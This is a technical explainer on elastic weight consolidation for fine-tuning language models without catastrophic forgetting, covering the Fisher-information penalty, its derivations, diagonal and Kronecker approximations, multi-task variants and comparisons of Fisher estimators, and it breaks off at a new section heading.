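# Elastic weight consolidation for large language models and the cost of Fisher information

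## What is elastic weight consolidation, and why apply it to a language model?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on new data while limiting the harm to its existing abilities. It adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, move away from their old values. The penalty grows faster for the weights that those abilities depend on most. Researchers at DeepMind devised EWC in 2016 for small networks that classified handwritten digits and played video games. Others have since tried it on language models with billions of weights.

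Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They trained OLMo 2 Instruct, an openly documented chat model, on a further 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of plain text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo, one language per model. The version with 7 billion weights improved at the new languages, and its average score for translating into them rose from 20.1 to 30.7. But its score on a test of following explicit English instructions fell from 67.5% to 45.6%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 79.6% to 60.8%. After the Hausa training, its score on a set of short programming problems fell from 44.5% to 12.8%. Some damage remained even when about half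 of the weights were frozen during training. Asked in English how to look after a wooden table, an Igbo model trained this way advised the user to "clean ya na a soft duster".

Teaching a model new facts can have the same effect. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B on the biographies of 200 invented authors. Accuracy on questions about the authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell 19.6 points.

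Losses are not always this large. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models before and after common kinds of further training. They counted the questions that a model got right before and wrong after, then subtracted the number expected from guessing alone. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and tended to be lower in larger models. They also point out that a new wrong answer may only mean that the knowledge has become harder to draw out. The severe cases above come from narrow training on one language or one body of facts, and someone with a single downloaded model and a single dataset is likely to train it in the same way.

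### What training does to the weights

A language model is a long calculation that takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The weights, written together as θ, are the numbers that the calculation multiplies and adds along the way. Training needs a score for how badly the model is doing, and that score is the loss. For a text of T tokens the usual loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log P(token t | the tokens before it).

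A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. One that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which makes it easier to interpret, and lower is better for both. The second model has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens each time.

The gradient of the loss holds one number per weight, which tells how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A basic training step moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

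θ ← θ − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats such steps over an enormous general collection of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and carries on with a smaller, more specific dataset.

That rule leads to forgetting because the gradient comes only from the new data. If a weight contributes to English arithmetic, and changing it lowers the loss on Hausa web pages, the step changes it regardless of the effect on arithmetic.

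### The penalty

EWC puts a stand-in for that missing cost into the loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

- L_new(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new data.
- θ_i is the current value of weight number i, and the sum runs over all the weights.
- θ*_i is the value that weight had before the new training began. These saved values are the anchor weights.
- F_i is the importance of weight i to the old behaviour. EWC takes it from the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when a weight changes slightly.
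- λ is the penalty strength, a single number chosen by whoever runs the training. At λ = 0 the method is plain fine-tuning, and at a very large λ the weights with any importance at all barely move.

Suppose λ is 100 and two weights have each moved by 0.1. If the first has an importance of 2, its movement adds 1.0 to the loss. If the second has an importance of 0.02, the same movement adds only 0.01. Training on the new task can therefore change the second weight almost freely, but can shift the first only where that brings a large improvement. The penalty's gradient, λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i), pulls each weight back towards its anchor, and this pull grows with distance like that of a spring, which is why the method is called "elastic".

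The formula and the spring analogy come from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They reasoned that a large network can perform a task equally well with many different weight settings, so a good solution to a new task probably lies near the solution to the old one. The penalty steers training towards that nearby solution.

Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each task applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so that each was as hard as the original but needed a different solution. The network learned the tasks one after another and never saw an earlier task's data again. With plain training, it forgot the old tasks. A penalty of the same strength for every weight protected the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second. When the Fisher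 values set the strength of the penalty for each weight, the network learned the new task and kept the old one. Since the uniform penalty also kept the weights close to their old values, the improvement over it can be credited to the importance values. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They again found much less forgetting on shuffled and on rotated digits, though the network learned the new tasks slightly less well.

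In a second, harder test, an agent played ten Atari games in turn, returning to each several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added up its scores, counting human level on each game as 1. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10. The agent learned to play several games with EWC, but it fell short of ten separate networks trained on one game each. Besides the EWC formula, the agent also had some weights specific to each game and a short-term store of recent experience for each game, which it replayed while learning.

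All of these networks were small by present standards. The digit classifier in the main comparison had two hidden layers of 400 units, or about 478,000 weights, and the Atari network had between six and seven million. Kirkpatrick and colleagues described the computational overhead as minimal, with running time proportional to the number of weights and the number of training examples. They counted three stored values per weight: the weight itself, its anchor and its importance.

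### Why people who fine-tune language models want it

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, notes that a large proportion of studies of continual learning, the field concerned with learning tasks in sequence, still include EWC as a baseline. EWC is attractive for language models mainly because people who download a model's weights usually cannot get its original training data. The surest way to keep an old ability is to continue training on the data that produced it, but Prashant and colleagues observe that the pretraining data of most modern language models are partly or wholly proprietary. Most people also cannot afford to repeat pretraining, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call prohibitively expensive in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models.

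EWC avoids this by compressing the old data into two lists of numbers, θ* and F, after which the new training requires no old examples. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) used EWC in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* to train a 2-billion-weight Gemma2 model on Lithuanian web text without access to the original training data.

EWC still needs a sample of the old data, or a substitute from elsewhere, but uses it only once. The anchors are just the downloaded weights, but computing the Fisher information F requires examples of the behaviour worth protecting. Šliogeris and colleagues used the questions and answers of MMLU in place of the missing pretraining text, and acknowledge that this choice still needs a theoretical justification.

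The main alternatives make different demands:

- Replay mixes old data, or text that the old model itself generates, into the new training.
- Output matching, also called distillation, penalizes the model when its output probabilities drift from those of the old model on the same inputs.
- Modular methods give each task its own added weights and leave the shared ones alone.
- Selective freezing holds a chosen part of the network fixed and trains the rest.
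- Merging lets fine-tuning run its course and afterwards combines the new weights with the old.

Lack of access to the original training data is a somewhat weaker reason to use EWC on a language model, because the model, unlike a digit classifier, can generate its own examples for replay. EWC's remaining advantage is that it adds no text to process during the new training.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and what Adam stores

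How heavy the penalty is to carry depends on how much the fine-tuning already keeps in memory. In full-parameter fine-tuning every weight can change. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with

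W₀ + BA,

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 between them. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old model.

LoRA can still cause forgetting. It leaves W₀ unchanged, so deleting BA restores the old model, but while BA is in place it can alter every entry of the matrix the model computes with, and the old abilities can suffer. In the invented-authors experiment of Prashant and colleagues, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 7.4 points on four general tests with LoRA and 9.6 with full fine-tuning. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds an extra network to repair LoRA-tuned models that have lost general ability. When LoRA forgets much less than full fine-tuning, it may also have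 learned less. In the experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight model lost 9.0% of its English chat and instruction-following performance with a LoRA variant and 34.1% with full fine-tuning, but the LoRA variant did not improve the model's score for translating into the new languages.

LoRA's saving in memory has less to do with the weights than with the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or a close relative. Adam, as Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined it, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains:

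m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here g is the weight's current gradient, and the suggested settings are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂. The second average, v, is the squared-gradient accumulator. After a correction for the averages starting at zero, the step is proportional to m divided by the square root of v, so a weight with consistently large gradients does not take correspondingly large steps.

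These averages take up more room than the model. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on the memory needs of large-scale training, counts 16 bytes per weight for Adam in the common arrangement that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts the same count:

| Stored for each trained weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
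| A more precise 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradient (m) | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient (v) | 4 |

At 16 bytes per weight, training a model with 7 billion weights takes 112 gigabytes of memory, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. A frozen weight needs only 2 bytes. By freezing the original weights, LoRA cut the memory for fine-tuning GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes in tests by Hu and colleagues.

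EWC also stores two values for each weight, the anchor and the importance. Chen and colleagues rate the storage needs of penalty-based methods as low, and they may well be low compared with those of an archive of old training data. But F has one entry for every weight in the model. The 2016 digit classifier needed fewer than half a million entries, while a 7-billion-weight language model needs 7 billion. Whoever trains the model has to estimate them all from gradients before the new training starts and keep them available until it ends.

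## Why would Fisher information tell us which weights matter?

EWC bases its importance values on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change when each weight leaves its final value. The gradient of the old loss would not distinguish the weights well, because by the end of training it is close to zero for all of them. If a weight still had a large gradient, training would still be moving it.

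### The definition

Take one input x and one possible output y. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. Let g be the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to all the weights, evaluated at the anchor weights θ*. The Fisher information matrix is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself:

F = E_x E_y [ g gᵀ ]

As van de Ven points out, the definition contains two averages. One is over inputs x from the old data, and the other is over possible outputs y, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. The product g gᵀ is a table with one row and one column per weight, and entry (i, j) of F is the average of g_i × g_j. The importance values F_i in the EWC penalty are the diagonal entries, where i = j, so each is the average of a squared gradient.

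This definition does not involve correct answers, so a weight can have a high Fisher value because the model relies on it for a mistake it makes consistently.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and only two possible tokens, and gives the first a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for the first token and −p for the second. Weighted by the model's probabilities, these gradients always average to zero, so their average can't show how much the weight matters. The Fisher information F is the average of their squares, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). At θ = 0, both tokens are equally likely and F is 0.25. At θ = 4, the first token has a probability of 0.982 and F is only 0.018, because a small change in θ now hardly alters the prediction.

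### From the Fisher matrix to a change in outputs

The link between F and the model's behaviour runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Between the old model and the same model with its weights shifted by a small amount δ, it is

KL = E [ log p_θ*(y | x) − log p_θ*+δ(y | x) ],

where the average again runs over old inputs and the old model's predictions. A second-order Taylor expansion of the last term gives

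log p_θ*+δ ≈ log p_θ* + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H holds the second derivatives of the log-probability. Three things then happen when this goes into the formula for the KL divergence:

1. The two log p_θ* terms cancel.
2. The term with g disappears. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and that gradient equals the average of g.
3. Differentiating the same identity again shows that the average of H plus the average of g gᵀ is zero. The average of H is therefore −F.

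What remains is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

For the one-weight model at θ = 0, a shift of 0.1 gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125, which agrees with the exact divergence to three significant figures.

Replacing δ with θ − θ* and dropping the off-diagonal entries turns this expression into ½ Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)², the EWC penalty before multiplication by λ. EWC is therefore an approximate form of output matching that uses the distance the weights have moved to estimate the drift in the output probabilities. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) notes that, for game-playing agents, the penalty protects the probabilities an agent gives to its actions, averaged over the situations it meets, regardless of how the task rewards those actions.

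### The Bayesian route

Kirkpatrick and colleagues reached the formula from a different direction. In Bayesian statistics, one describes uncertainty about the weights with a probability distribution over all possible settings. The distribution before seeing some data is the prior, and the distribution afterwards is the posterior. If A is the old data and B the new, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

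The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss. The second is the posterior after the old task, A, which serves as the prior for the new one. This posterior contains all the information about the weights that task A's data provide, so if we could compute it exactly, we could discard those data without losing any of that information.

Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a realistic neural network. EWC substitutes a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) fitted around the posterior's peak. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps:

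- Training on A ended at θ*, a minimum of −log p(θ | A), so the slope there is zero.
- A second-order Taylor expansion around θ* then leaves only a constant and a quadratic term, ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H_A (θ − θ*), where H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(θ | A).
- H_A is approximately N_A × F plus a contribution from the original prior, where N_A is the number of examples in A.
- EWC ignores the original prior, keeps only the diagonal of F, and replaces N_A with the adjustable penalty strength λ.

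The Gaussian's precision, the inverse of its variance, is proportional to F. The old data tightly determine a weight with high Fisher information. A weight with low Fisher information could change a lot without making the model fit the old data much worse, so EWC lets it move.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues give two practical reasons for using F instead of the second derivatives. F can be computed from first derivatives alone, which makes it easy to calculate even for large models. It is also positive semi-definite, meaning that δᵀFδ is never negative. Away from a minimum, the second derivatives don't guarantee this, so a penalty built from them could decrease as a weight moves away from its anchor.

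The Bayesian derivation also implies a value for λ. The usual training loss is an average over the N_B new tokens, whereas log p(B | θ) is a sum, so dividing the whole expression by N_B gives λ = N_A/N_B. For a model pretrained on a trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 200 million, λ would be 5,000. In practice people choose λ by trial, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did when they settled on 400 for their Atari agent after a search. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this tuning to check the Gaussian approximation. They multiply the curvature by a factor that should equal 1 if the approximation were accurate, so a best value far from 1 is a sign that it is poor.

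### What the derivations assume

Both derivations are accurate only when the weights stay close to their anchors, because both cut off a Taylor series after its second-order term. In the one-weight model at θ = 4, where the model is confident and F is 0.018, the quadratic formula estimates a KL divergence of about 0.14 for moving the weight back to 0. The exact value is 0.60, more than four times as much. F is low there because small changes in the weight barely affect the prediction, but moving the weight to 0 removes the model's confidence.

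The Bayesian version requires the old task's loss to be quadratic, with the same curvature all the way from the old weights to the new ones. Keeping the weight changes small is one way to meet this condition. If the loss really were quadratic, the penalty with the full matrix would be exact however far the weights moved.

The Bayesian derivation also requires the old model to have converged. If the old loss still had a slope at θ*, the expansion would contain a linear term that EWC leaves out. Huszár also assumes near-perfect predictions on the old task so that the Fisher matrix can replace the second derivatives. No language model can predict text that well, because several next tokens are often plausible, but the replacement also works when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the tokens.

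The KL derivation holds at any weights, whether or not training has converged, because it compares the new model with the old model and not with the data. This matters when someone downloads a model and has to estimate F from substitute data, as Šliogeris and colleagues did with MMLU questions. The Bayesian argument gives little support for doing this, since the model did not reach its weights by minimizing its loss on MMLU. Under the KL derivation, a Fisher matrix computed from the model's own predictions on those questions still has a clear meaning. It protects the model's behaviour on text like MMLU, but not necessarily on other text.

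### A worked example with two weights

Suppose both anchors are 1, and the Fisher values are 4 for the first weight and 0.04 for the second. The new task would like both weights to be 2, and its loss is ½ Σ(θ_i − 2)². Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

θ_i = 1 + 1/(1 + λF_i).

| Penalty | First weight | Second weight | New-task loss | Estimated old-task cost, ½ ΣF_i(θ_i − 1)² |
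|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.02 |
| Fisher values, λ = 1 | 1.2 | 1.96 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Fisher values, λ = 100 | 1.002 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| Uniform value of 2.02, λ = 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

With λ = 1, the second weight moves almost all the way to its new target, while the first moves only a fifth of the way. This removes about two-thirds of the new task's starting loss of 1 and raises the old task's loss by about a twentieth as much as plain training does. The uniform penalty, which applies the average of the two Fisher values to both weights, does worse on both tasks.

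Only the product λF_i enters the formula, so at λ = 100 the unimportant weight settles where the important one did at λ = 1. An error that made every Fisher value ten times too small would therefore do no harm if the search for λ covered a wide enough range. But no choice of λ can correct an error in the ratio between two weights' Fisher values.

### What the diagonal leaves out

The example treats the two weights as if they affected the model separately, but weights usually act together. Suppose the Fisher matrix is

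F = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]].

The negative entries mean that the two weights have nearly opposite effects on the output, as when the model mostly uses the difference between them. Increasing both by the same amount then changes little. Leaving out the common factor of ½, the costs are:

| Move (δ₁, δ₂) | Full matrix, δᵀFδ | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8 | 2 |

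The diagonal penalty is ten times too large for a nearly harmless move and about half as large as it should be for a damaging one. The excess penalty reduces plasticity because it discourages changes that could help the new task with little harm to the old one, while the insufficient penalty reduces stability. Raising λ gives more protection against the damaging move, but it also increases the penalty on the harmless one.

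People use the diagonal anyway because the full matrix is impractically large. The diagonal is no larger than the model, but the number of entries in the full matrix is the square of the number of weights. For the 2016 digit classifier, with 478,000 weights, that means nearly 230 billion entries, or about 0.9 terabytes at four bytes each. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix would take about 98 million terabytes even at two bytes per entry.

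To test their diagonal, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single Atari game, added random noise to its weights and recorded the score. Noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly over all weights, so the diagonal does rank the weights usefully. They then confined the noise to directions that, by the Fisher estimate, should not affect the output at all, but the score fell as much as it had with noise concentrated on the low-Fisher weights. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. The same error occurs in the one-weight model at θ = 4, though the experiment does not show how much of the error comes from dropping the off-diagonal entries and how much from measuring curvature at a single point.

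The diagonal can be compared directly with the full Fisher matrix only in a very small network. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model was small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in a graphics card's memory. They estimated the matrix from 1,024 gradients at each of nine noise levels, and measured the diagonal's error as a fraction of the full matrix's overall size. The error was close to 1.0 at every noise level, about the same as for a matrix of zeros.

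The measure behind that figure adds up squared errors over all entries, and almost all the entries of a large matrix lie off the diagonal, so many small interactions can together outweigh the diagonal without mattering much for any particular change to the weights. Diagonal EWC can still be useful, as it clearly is on shuffled digits. But the test makes it unlikely that the off-diagonal entries are negligible.

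### Approximations between the diagonal and the full matrix

Wang and colleagues found an unusually efficient alternative for diffusion models. At high noise levels, the gradients from different images point in almost the same direction u, so the full Fisher matrix is close to a multiple of u uᵀ. Storing u takes no more memory than storing a diagonal. The penalty then depends only on how far the weights have moved along u, so movement at right angles to u is not penalized. Together with replay of generated images, this penalty more than halved forgetting relative to the baselines on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The argument for a single dominant direction relies on how diffusion models handle very noisy images, and it does not carry over to language models.

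Ritter and colleagues used a more general compromise, the Kronecker-factored approximation. It ignores interactions between different layers but keeps those within a layer. Consider a layer that multiplies its inputs a by a weight matrix W. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is e_i × a_j, where e_i is the gradient with respect to that output. The Fisher entry for two weights in the layer is therefore an average of four numbers multiplied together:

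E[e_i a_j e_k a_l] ≈ E[e_i e_k] × E[a_j a_l].

The right-hand side makes the approximation that the inputs and the output gradients are independent, so two small matrices can replace one much larger one. S holds the averages for pairs of inputs, and G holds those for pairs of outputs. The penalty for a change ΔW in the layer's weights is half the sum of the products of matching entries in ΔW and G ΔW S.

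For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact Fisher block would have about 281 trillion entries. The two factors have 33.6 million in total, only twice as many as the diagonal. Evaluating the penalty takes two matrix multiplications per layer, while the diagonal needs one multiplication per weight. The derivation is a little more complicated for a language model, because the model applies the same layer at every position in the text, so each gradient is a sum over positions.

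Ritter and colleagues tested the idea on 50 shuffled versions of the MNIST digits, learned in sequence. They deliberately limited the network's capacity by giving it two hidden layers of 100 units. With Kronecker factors, average accuracy across the 50 tasks stayed above 90%, almost as high as for a network trained on all the data together. The diagonal did markedly worse. The best multiplier was 3, fairly near the ideal of 1. At that setting, the Kronecker version performed about equally well on the first and latest tasks. No multiplier they tried gave the diagonal a comparable balance. At 100, both versions stayed accurate on the first task but learned new ones poorly.

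This is good evidence that interactions within a layer matter, at least when a small network has to learn many unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning a large model once is much less demanding, so errors from the diagonal approximation may matter less there.

### More than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights near the solutions to both earlier tasks, with one penalty for each, and noted that the two quadratic penalties add up to a single quadratic penalty. In their Atari experiments, they added a penalty for each game, anchored at the network's weights when the penalty was added.

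Huszár objected that this counts the first task twice. The weights at the end of task B are already a compromise between A and B, because the penalty for A was active while the network learned B. Adding another penalty around A's solution pulls the weights towards A again.

An example with a single weight θ shows the bias. Let task A's loss be ½θ² and task B's loss be ½(θ − 1)². Training on A ends at 0, and training on B with λ = 1 then ends at 0.5, which is also the best compromise between the two tasks. Suppose task C does not depend on this weight, so the weight should stay at 0.5. Separate penalties anchored at 0 and 0.5 move it to 0.25. Huszár's version adds the two Fisher values and anchors the sum at the latest solution, which keeps the weight at 0.5.

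Applying the Laplace approximation again after each task leads to this rule in general:

penalty = ½ Σ_i (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i + …) (θ_i − θ*_latest,i)²

Huszár conceded that a larger λ for later tasks can partly offset the bias, so experiments that tune λ automatically might never reveal it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues published a short reply in the same journal in 2018, and its title summarizes their defence: *The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*. The two positions are compatible, since a penalty can work well without following from the Bayesian derivation.

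Later experiments support Huszár on average accuracy. On the 50 shuffled-digit tasks, Ritter and colleagues got higher accuracy throughout training with a single penalty than with one penalty per task, and the gap was widest with the diagonal approximation. But Schwarz and colleagues showed that moving the anchor to the latest weights makes a network perform worse on its oldest tasks, because the penalty no longer holds it near those tasks' own solutions. Both results make sense if double-counting favours early tasks, since removing it should then raise average accuracy but lower accuracy on the earliest tasks.

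The single penalty is also cheaper. One penalty per task means storing another set of anchors and another set of Fisher values each time, whereas Huszár's version needs one of each, however many tasks there have been. Schwarz and colleagues built on this in a method they named online EWC. After task k, it updates the stored Fisher values by

F*_k = γ F*_(k−1) + F_k,

with γ below 1, so that older tasks gradually lose their hold. If γ is 0.95, a task's Fisher values count for about 60% of their original size ten tasks later. The fading is deliberate. A network of fixed size eventually runs out of free weights, and Schwarz and colleagues would rather it forgot old tasks gradually than failed to learn new ones. They also normalize each task's Fisher values, whose overall size can otherwise vary enough to give some tasks much more protection than others.

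The running sum adds another approximation, because each F_k is computed at the weights the network had after task k, and later training changes those weights. Recomputing every earlier Fisher matrix at the latest weights would require the old data. Ritter and colleagues used that data as a check and found that recomputing made no significant difference to accuracy on the shuffled digits.

Online EWC has since become a common form of the method. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) describes it as the "more mathematically sound variant", and van de Ven uses it too. In *NORACL*, Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) replace the running sum with a moving average, where the weights on the old and new values add up to 1. They also show mathematically, for a simplified stream of tasks, that a fixed network under EWC steadily loses its capacity to learn as tasks accumulate.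 To address this, they add neurons whose Fisher values start at zero, so they are initially free to change.

For a single round of fine-tuning, all these versions reduce to the same penalty. A downloaded chat model has usually been through several stages of training, but its user typically has only the final weights. Huszár's argument gives a reason to anchor the penalty at those weights, because they already contain whatever compromise the earlier stages reached. Developers seldom publish Fisher values, so the user has to make a single estimate of them that covers all the behaviour worth keeping.

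## How is the Fisher estimated for a model that predicts tokens?

The Fisher information averages over old inputs and over the model's possible outputs, and a program can approximate both averages. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not explain how they computed it and released no official code. Other researchers wrote their own versions, so two papers reporting EWC results may have used quite different importance values. Van de Ven compared the common versions.

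### Five estimators

Let g_i(x, y) be the derivative of log p(y | x) with respect to weight i, evaluated at the anchor weights, and let N be the number of old examples.

- The exact version covers every example and every possible label: F_i = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_y p(y | x) g_i(x, y)².
- The exact version on a subset applies the same formula to a few hundred randomly chosen examples.
- The sampled Fisher draws one label ŷ for each example from the model's own probabilities: F_i = (1/N) Σ_x g_i(x, ŷ)².
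- The empirical Fisher uses the label y that comes with the example in the data: F_i = (1/N) Σ g_i(x, y)².
- The batched empirical Fisher adds up the gradients of b examples before squaring, and then averages over the N/b batches: F_i = (b/N) Σ_batches (Σ_examples g_i(x, y))².

The batched version probably exists because PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to train networks, normally returns one combined gradient for a whole batch. To square each example's gradient, researchers have to run the examples one at a time. Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular libraries for continual learning, square the combined gradient, and van de Ven suspects that this is the most common version in the field.

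The comparison used two small benchmarks. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and Split CIFAR-10 does the same with ten classes of small photographs. The network had a separate output layer for each task, so each prediction was between only two labels. Van de Ven ran every version 30 times and reported its accuracy at the best λ, along with the total training time.

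| Version | Split MNIST | Time | Split CIFAR-10 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12% | 121 s | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 58 s | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled | 99.12% | 101 s | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 99.12% | 100 s | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched empirical (b = 128) | 99.11% | 58 s | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 85.41% | 53 s | 69.53% | 627 s |

EWC beat plain training by more than 13 points on both benchmarks with every version of the Fisher. The versions performed almost equally on Split MNIST. On Split CIFAR-10 the exact versions did best, and van de Ven regards their advantage as significant. However, the largest gap, 1.6 points between exact and empirical, is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs were independent, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

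The versions differ more clearly in training time. On Split CIFAR-10, EWC added 345 seconds to training with the exact version, 190 with one label per example, and about 40 with either batches or a subset of 500 examples. Van de Ven therefore recommends using fewer examples to save time, while keeping the calculation exact. The exact calculation takes only two gradients per example here, because each task has two labels.

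The best λ also varied widely between implementations. On Split MNIST, it was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one. Van de Ven advises against copying λ from a paper that used a different implementation. The copied value could easily make the penalty too weak to notice, or so strong that the network could not learn.

### A prediction at 90%

The model from the Fisher derivation, with one weight and two possible tokens, shows how the estimators differ. Suppose it gives the first token a probability p of 0.9. The gradient is 0.1 if the label is the first token and −0.9 if it is the second, and the exact Fisher information, p(1 − p), is 0.09.

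The empirical Fisher is 0.01 wherever the first token appears in the data and 0.81 wherever the second does. The sampled Fisher takes the same two values, but with the model's own probabilities, so it averages to the true value, 0.09. A single draw has a standard deviation of 0.24, so about 700 draws are needed to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true value.

The average of the empirical Fisher depends on how often the model is right when it is 90% sure:

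| Share of cases where the first token is correct | Average empirical value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.17 |

The empirical Fisher matches the exact value only if the model is calibrated, meaning that tokens it predicts with 90% probability occur 90% of the time. Tuning λ can correct an error common to all the weights, but a model may be overconfident on one kind of text and underconfident on another. The empirical Fisher then protects the weights used for the first kind too much and those used for the second too little.

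Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, warned that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a statistical estimate of the Fisher, because its labels do not come from the model. The two converge only if the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Kunstner and colleagues think that deep learning rarely meets both conditions, so they reject the usual defence that the two converge once the model fits the data well. In a simple classification problem, they found large discrepancies even at the best possible weights, although the models classified at least 85% of cases correctly.

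In the extreme case, a large network has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Its gradients on the data labels are all close to zero, so the empirical Fisher is too, although the loss still curves upwards around the solution. Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in virtually all cases and note that drawing a label from the model takes no more computation than looking one up. Some programs use the model's most likely label instead of drawing one, but this brings the bias back and would give 0.01 every time in the example.

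Their paper is about optimizers, which use the Fisher to choose the direction of each step. EWC may be less sensitive to errors in the Fisher, since using the empirical version lowered accuracy only slightly in van de Ven's tests.

Two recent papers keep the empirical Fisher's labels and try to correct its values in other ways. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) reverses the sign of the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, before computing the gradient. The probability of 0.9 in the example becomes 0.1, so the value for a correct label rises from 0.01 to 0.81. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the gradient at the model's output. In the one-weight model, every example then contributes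 1. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of everyday objects, this change alone raised accuracy by 2.00 points over ordinary EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

Both repairs give values that differ from the Fisher. The exact Fisher also falls as the model grows more confident, but more slowly than the empirical one. At a probability of 0.99, the exact value is 0.0099, while the empirical value on a correct label is 0.0001. With reversed logits, importance instead rises towards 1. The argument for these repairs is the weakness already seen at θ = 4, where later training can move the weights far enough to destroy a confident answer even though a tiny change would not.

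Wiest also justifies the empirical Fisher without relying on its resemblance to the true Fisher. To first order, the penalty built from the empirical Fisher equals the squared change in each old example's loss, averaged over the old examples. It therefore discourages changes in the model's loss on those examples, whereas a penalty built from the true Fisher discourages changes in the model's predictions.

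### From labels to tokens

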